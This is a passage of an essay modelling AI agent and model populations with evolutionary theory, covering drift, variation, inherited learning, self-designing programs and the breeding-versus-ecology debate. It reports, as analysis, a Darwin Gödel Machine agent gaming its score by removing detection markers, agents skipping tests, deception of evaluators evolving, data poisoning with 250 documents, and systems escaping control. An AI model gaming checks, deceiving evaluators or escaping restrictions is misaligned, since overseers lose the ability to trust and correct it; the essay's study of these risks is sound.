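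Indirect evidence suggests that most forks don't last long. In many of their analyses, Longpre and colleagues count only downloads of models less than a year old. This excludes many automated downloads, and they reason that better or more efficient versions usually appear well within a year. Laufer and colleagues found that the ten largest families grew slowly at first, then quickly, and then levelled off. This would happen if developers moved on to newer base models, but a family could also level off because most of the useful adaptations already existed.

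If forks are short-lived, selection has little time to accumulate changes in their weights. Most fine-tunes are only one step from a base model, and fine-tuning starts over with each new base model. Forks therefore seem to restore a good deal of variation among agents that run on open weights, especially in cost, speed and specialised skills, though less than one would expect from the number of forks. They seem to restore very little among agents that run on closed models.

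A small amount of variation may be enough for harmful traits to take hold, since a single fork could introduce one that then spreads, as skipping tests did in the software market.

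## New variation and deliberate change

Fisher's theorem describes a single round of selection. Selection can't change a population of identical agents in that round, but someone may edit a prompt or publish a fork before the next one. How long uniformity slows selection depends on how quickly new variants appear, how many survive, and how much fitter they are than the agents they compete with.

### Bacteria that began as one clone

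In February 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski founded twelve populations of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* from a single ancestral strain. The populations began with practically no genetic variation, apart from a harmless marker that distinguished six of them from the other six. Each day the researchers move 1% of every population to a fresh flask containing a little sugar, where it multiplies a hundredfold in about 6.6 generations. They also freeze samples, which can be revived later to compete directly with their evolved descendants.

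Lenski's group measures fitness as the ratio of the two growth rates in such a competition. After 2,000 generations, or about ten months, the populations were on average about 37% fitter than the ancestor. After 50,000 generations they were about 70% fitter, so more than half of the gain came in the first 4% of the generations.

Fisher's theorem would have correctly predicted a rate of adaptation close to zero on the first day, but it would have failed as a forecast for the year because mutation soon supplied the missing variation. Fitness rose by an average of less than 0.02 percentage points a generation over the first 2,000 generations, which requires a standard deviation in fitness of only about 1.5% at any one time.

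Some variants took far longer to appear. *E. coli* normally can't feed on citrate when oxygen is present, and one of the twelve populations evolved the ability after about 31,500 generations. The flasks had always contained plenty of citrate, so the ability would have been useful from the start, but selection couldn't favor it until the right mutations had occurred.

Bacteria mutate spontaneously, and each flask holds hundreds of millions of them by the end of the day. The comparison with agents is weak here because software is normally copied exactly, so a thousand copies of a customer-service agent could run for years without producing a variant. Most new variation among agents comes from people and programs that change them, and those changes can be aimed at a goal.

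### New variants against drift

A finite population also loses variation by chance. Let H be the probability that two members picked at random belong to different types. If each generation consists of n random copies of the previous one, then on average

Hₜ = H₀(1 − 1/n)ᵗ

With four lineages, half of H disappears in between two and three generations. With a thousand, it takes about 700.

Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, applies this equation to a model that developers retrain, generation after generation, on samples of its own parent's output. The samples play the part of the population, and rare knowledge is what drift removes. Adding m samples of real data in each generation stops the decline. If m is much smaller than n, diversity settles at

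H ≈ H* × 2m / (2m + 1)

where H* is the diversity of the real data. In Gilestro's simulations, the exact version of this formula was accurate to within 0.5%.

New variants have the same effect in a population of N agents. Suppose that people alter each copy with probability μ, and that every alteration creates a type that did not exist before. Two agents then belong to the same type only if nobody altered either of them and they came either from the same parent, which has probability 1/N, or from two parents of the same type. If F is the probability that two agents match, the balance between new variation and drift is

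F = (1 − μ)²[1/N + (1 − 1/N)F]

Leaving out the very small terms gives F = 1/(2Nμ + 1), and therefore

H = 2Nμ / (2Nμ + 1)

Here Nμ is the number of new variants per generation. Replacing Nμ with m gives Gilestro's formula with H* equal to 1. Motoo Kimura and James Crow published the equivalent result for sexual organisms in 1964, with a 4 in place of the 2 because each individual carries two copies of every gene.

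| New variants per generation | Probability that two agents differ | Effective number of variants |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2% | 1.02 |
| 0.1 | 17% | 1.2 |
| 1 | 67% | 3 |
| 10 | 95% | 21 |
| 100 | 99.5% | 201 |

The last column is 1/F, the same measure of concentration as the effective number of base models. Diversity depends on how many new variants arrive, not on their share of the population. As a parallel, Gilestro cites a finding that about 250 documents can install a rare behaviour in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, even though the largest were trained on twenty times as much data as the smallest.

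For agents, the number of new variants per generation, m, depends on the layer. Only a few companies can add a new base model, so m may be below 1 for base models if a generation is a month. Thousands of customers write system prompts, so m for prompts could be in the hundreds. Base models could therefore remain uniform for years while the prompts used with them stayed varied.

Reaching this balance takes roughly N/(2m + 1) generations. With one new variant per generation, that is about seven generations for twenty agents but over 300,000 for a million agents, by which time the market will have changed completely. The formula also treats all types as equally fit, so it shows how much variety accumulates without selection, and some of that variety may have no effect on fitness.

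A variant with an advantage spreads much faster. In a market of a thousand agents, a single agent with a 10% advantage has a 9% chance of taking over, and if it succeeds, it takes about 120 generations to exceed 99% of the population. If one such variant appears every generation, the first successful one arrives after about 11 generations on average, so most of the delay is the time it takes to spread. If one appears only every hundred generations, the average wait is about 1,100 generations, and the shortage of variation causes most of the delay.

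When people copy whole agents, two improvements that arise in different agents compete, and one may eliminate the other. Merging models can combine such improvements. In Gilestro's experiments, merged language models outperformed each of their specialised parents when the merge kept each parent's strongest contribution, but training a child model on the average of its parents' outputs cancelled the benefit of having several parents. Models could no longer be merged if they had learned conflicting conventions, though they still could if they had only drifted apart.

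### Selection, inherited learning and search

A developer who can see what is wrong with an agent doesn't have to wait for a lucky variant. The model by Lo and Zhao in which a population chooses between two actions gives a measure of how much time this saves. Let p be the probability that the first action succeeds and f the share of a lineage's members that choose it. If f differs from p, its best value, the lineage loses growth in each generation equal to

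R = p log(p/f) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − f))

They call this loss growth regret. Near the best behaviour, the loss is proportional to the square of the gap between f and p, so halving the gap cuts the loss to about a quarter.

In their main example, p changes permanently from 0.4 to 0.6. One individual in 10,000 already behaves in the way that is now best, and the rest keep the old behaviour. The initial loss is 0.081 per generation, which is also the growth advantage of the adapted lineage.

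With selection alone, the logarithm of the adapted lineage's odds rises by that 0.081 in an average generation. If the lineage starts with a small share q₀, the time it needs grows in proportion to

log(1/q₀) / 0.081

Each tenfold reduction in the starting share therefore adds about 28 generations. If no individual has the new behaviour at the start, the population never adapts.

With inherited learning, the old lineage closes a fraction λ of its remaining gap in each generation and passes the improvement on. After t generations, the gap is (1 − λ)ᵗ of its original size. Loss scales with the square of the gap, so with λ = 0.1 it falls to 1% of its initial value in about 22 generations (0.9⁴⁴ ≈ 0.01). The starting share has little effect.

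The third mechanism adds a search. Before learning, the agent produces n variants of its behaviour, and each closes a random fraction of the gap, anywhere between zero and a maximum of ρ. An evaluator keeps the best one. Search raises the long-run rate at which the loss declines by 2Gₙ(ρ), where Gₙ(ρ) is the average reduction in the logarithm of the gap from the best of n attempts. In the most favourable case, ρ = 1, a single attempt can get arbitrarily close to the target, and

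Gₙ(1) = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n

This sum grows about as fast as log n, so search adds at best about 2 log n. Going from 10 variants to 1,000 multiplies the gain by only about two and a half. If one attempt can close at most half of the gap, the gain is limited no matter how many variants there are.

The table gives the average number of generations needed in the example, with ρ = 0.5 for the three searches.

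| Loss still remaining | Selection alone | Inherited learning | Search, 1 variant | Search, 5 variants | Search, 10 variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 125 | 11 | 3.4 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 145 | 22 | 6.2 | 4.1 | 3.9 |
| 0.1% | 160 | 33 | 9.0 | 5.9 | 5.2 |

These results show that a population with low heritable variance can still adapt quickly. Inherited learning makes the two lineages more alike, which reduces the heritable variance between them and weakens selection, yet the population adapts several times faster than it does by selection. A population with no adapted individuals takes about as long to adapt as one with a few. Most of the change comes from the difference between parents and offspring, which the Price equation includes and Fisher's theorem leaves out.

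However, the assumptions favour learning and search. The model has two lineages and no mutation. Learning and every variant always move behaviour towards the new optimum, but prompt rewrites and retraining are rarely that reliable. The evaluator is outside the agent and always identifies the best variant. The effectiveness of learning, the number of variants and the reach of each attempt stay fixed.

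Learning must also be effective enough to beat selection in the long run, though in the example this only requires λ to exceed 0.078. At λ = 0.01, learning takes 223 generations to reduce the loss to 1%, while selection takes 145. An organisation that learns almost nothing from each version of its agent would therefore do better to copy a rival's agent.

More search is not always worth its cost. If learning costs one unit per generation and each variant costs 0.05, total cost in the model is lowest with nine variants when ρ = 1, five when ρ = 0.5 and three when ρ = 0.2. At ρ = 0.005, the agent saves money by not searching. Lo and Zhao contrast this with OpenAI's 10,000 agents working on one mathematical problem, where speed mattered more than expense. For a company tuning a customer-service agent, expense probably matters more, so it would test a handful of versions.

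### An evaluator with the wrong target

Deliberate change moves a lineage toward whatever the evaluator measures. Lo and Zhao repeat the analysis with an evaluator that rewards the wrong behaviour. The searching lineage approaches the wrong target exactly as fast as it would have approached the right one, and testing more variants gets it there sooner. Its measured performance keeps rising even when its real performance has stopped improving. Lo and Zhao cite a descendant in the Darwin Gödel Machine that earned a perfect score for avoiding invented tool calls by removing the markers used to detect them.

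Natural selection can still correct this error, because it responds to actual growth and not to the evaluator's score. The lineage with the right behaviour eventually outgrows the one pursuing the wrong target. But if the target is nearly right, the correction is very slow. Suppose the best behaviour is 0.6 and the evaluator's target is 0.55. The correct lineage then has a growth advantage of 0.005, so it would need roughly 1,800 generations to go from one individual in 10,000 to half of the population. The searching lineage needs only a few generations to get close to 0.55.

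The correction also needs some individuals with the right behaviour, which a completely uniform population lacks. Inherited learning can make change fast without standing variation, but it can't protect the population from an evaluator's mistakes in the way that variation can.

### Programs that design their successors

*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) models programs that design their own descendants. The model starts with a single program, so it has no standing variation. Each program suggests successors with certain probabilities, and people determine each successor's fitness by deciding how much computing power it receives. The possible designs form an endlessly branching tree in which no program returns to an earlier design. Biological mutation, by contrast, is random, usually small and roughly reversible.

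Mean fitness need not increase in such a population. Suppose that half of the programs have a fitness of 2 but design successors with a fitness of only 0.5, while the other half have a fitness of 1.2 and design successors like themselves. Mean fitness is 1.6 and the variance is 0.16, so selection alone would raise the mean by 0.1, to 1.7. But because the first half design much worse successors, the actual mean in the next generation is 0.76. The drop from 1.7 to 0.76, which Fisher's theorem omits, is about nine times as large as the gain from selection.

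A program's long-run success therefore depends on its descendants. In the theory, the measure of this success is the lineage exponent, the average factor by which those descendants multiply per generation over a very long time. This is a geometric mean, so factors of 2 and 0.5 average to 1. If one group of lineages reliably has a higher exponent than all others, it takes over, even if its founder was less fit than its rivals.

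Fitness is guaranteed to rise if every program also has at least some fixed chance, η, of producing a "locked" copy, which has the same fitness and from then on produces only copies of itself. If fitness also has an upper limit, the population's mean fitness converges to the highest value that any reachable design attains or approaches. This happens because a good design can't be lost once it is found, and the locked copies of better designs outgrow programs with lower fitness.

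Some parts of the AI industry are closer to this condition than others. Published weights stay available, so anyone can keep copying a good open model unchanged. A provider that retires a closed model removes every copy of it at once. Customers may then have to accept a successor that is worse for their purpose.

The theory also covers deception. If fitness is the sum of a program's real capability and its ability to deceive the people who evaluate it, and the two evolve independently, then both converge to their maximum under the same conditions. This result assumes that deception never lowers a program's fitness, which seems too pessimistic for a market in which customers or developers sometimes discover it. Evaluation by objective, automated tests would remove the reward for deceiving people, but not the reward for cheating on the tests.

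The model leaves out communication between programs, the merging of code from different lineages, and programs' responses to their rivals. Its theorems describe what happens after unlimited time, so they don't show how fast a population changes. The model is useful for the monoculture argument mainly because it shows that a population that begins with a single program can still reach the best available design, or fail to, for reasons unrelated to its initial variance.

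### Training that makes models alike

The case for a lasting shortage of variation comes from Kruijssen, who argues that training makes models converge. Kruijssen proves that if the data keep the same statistical pattern, training on enough of them reaches the lowest error possible for the chosen kind of model. In a stable environment, a developer therefore has no reason to keep variants that are slightly worse than the best model.

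Variation becomes valuable when the environment changes in a way that past data don't predict. A single model makes errors after every such change, however well its developers trained it. Kruijssen proposes keeping a swarm of models whose parameters continually mutate a little, and giving more weight to those that have recently been accurate. In tests on artificial data, the mutated swarm contained the best model after about 80% of the changes. The method worked best when the mutations changed the models about as fast as the environment was changing.

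Kruijssen tested this on linear regression, which fits straight-line relationships and is far simpler than a language model. Developers also train large models on different data and for different purposes, which creates new variation that the argument leaves out. The proposed remedy is a way to create heritable variation easily and deliberately, so if it works, developers could end the shortage by choosing to apply it.

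The argument is harder to dismiss when it is limited to two practices. Many developers test their models on the same benchmarks and train them on text that other models wrote. Gilestro reports that over 98% of the data in some documented alignment training was synthetic. Repeated training on model output removes rare knowledge first, and a lineage that has lost something completely can regain it only from outside. In one simulation, a population whose output lacked some items took that output as its new standard and never recovered them, whatever real data it later received.

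New variants could therefore appear every week and still differ little in the respects that matter. If all developers try to raise the same score, their changes shift the population's average, as a shared tendency in fine-tuning does, but the differences between their models stay small. Agents might improve quickly at programming but remain equally likely to flatter their users. Variation would then remain scarce in traits that no developer measures or tries to change, and selection on those traits would remain slow.

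### Breeding or ecology

If most new variants are made deliberately, it matters who makes them and why. The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels started a dispute about this in April 2026 with a paper on "evolvable AI" in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. The part of the abstract reprinted in the Living Library's *Evolvable AI* distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, where people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises without such control.

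*AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, predicts that AI will evolve faster than organisms because AI systems will be able to inherit acquired traits and improve themselves by design, instead of waiting for useful random mutations. Stuff South Africa describes another route from the paper, in which a language model could identify a function it lacks, then find and add the code for it, much as bacteria take up genes from other species. An agent could then gain in one step an ability that its own lineage would have needed many generations to evolve.

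Boudry and Friederich compare AI development to livestock breeding. They accept that AI systems could be a grave danger if they reproduced on their own, without supervision, which they call "going feral". In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry applies this distinction between breeding and going feral to the Darwin Gödel Machine, which Müller and colleagues had described as edging closer to an ecosystem. Boudry objects that people chose the programming benchmarks that determine which of its agents have offspring.

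The two sides disagree most clearly about open models. As Boudry quotes them, Müller and colleagues object that the breeding analogy assumes central control. When weights and agent templates are public, they are easy to copy and modify, and many users, hobbyists and competitors influence which variants succeed. Even if the original developer selects for docility, a platform may later select for engagement or the ability to evade filters. They think this process looks more like ecology than animal breeding.

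Boudry replies that breeding has usually been decentralised. Thousands of farmers and dog owners, each with their own preferences, produced medieval crop varieties and dog breeds. He adds that having many breeders with different aims makes it less likely that all AI systems will end up as one selfish type. Someone who breeds an agent to be addictive or to attack computers may do great harm, but in his view that harm comes from the breeder's intentions, not from blind selection.

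This disagreement is partly about words. A seller who keeps whichever agent earns the most may never notice that it earns more because it skips tests. Boudry can call the seller an unconscious breeder, and Müller and colleagues can call the market an ecosystem, but skipping tests becomes more common either way. The distinction matters in practice when people can see the harmful trait and want to remove it, because a breeder can stop breeding from an animal that bites.

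Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue in *Reply to Boudry* that people can judge complex AI systems only by their outward behaviour, which limits testing for rare but catastrophic failures. If an agent fails disastrously on one task in 10,000, a test of 1,000 tasks has only about a 10% chance of revealing the problem. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry concedes that relying on outward behaviour carries some risk but points out that breeders selected on outward traits for millennia without knowing anything about genes.

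Müller and colleagues also disagree with Boudry about whether selection for intelligence makes AI systems harder to control. Farmers selected cattle for milk and sheep for wool without making the animals harder to control, but Müller and colleagues fear that selection for cognitive ability will erode control. They also fear that any imperfect attempt to restrict reproduction will favour systems that escape the restrictions. Boudry answers that chess programs now far outplay every human and are as easy to control as ever. He thinks a drive for self-preservation would have to come from deliberate programming or from thousands of generations of blind selection.

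That time estimate is more convincing for some traits than for others. A coherent drive to survive might well take thousands of generations to build from small, undirected changes. But a developer can make an agent skip its tests or play selfishly by changing a few words in its prompt, and after that the trait only has to spread. Boudry also notes that AI companies retrain models that appear deceptive, which lowers the fitness of deception, but this works only against deception that the companies detect.

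If Müller and colleagues are right, a uniform population offers little protection by itself. One person with a copy of the weights could introduce the missing variant, and inherited learning could then improve it faster than selection among existing agents would. They recommend absolute, centralised human control over the reproduction of AI systems. A market with a few closed base models comes closer to that than one with many open forks, but the protection comes from the providers' control over copying, because a million identical agents running on published weights would be just as uniform and much harder to contain.

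On Boudry's view, the danger depends on what the breeders aim for and whether they keep control, so a lack of variation is neither necessary for safety nor enough to ensure it. His reply about open models even counts against uniformity. If many breeders with different preferences make it unlikely that every agent becomes selfish, a market with only three or four breeders has less of that protection.
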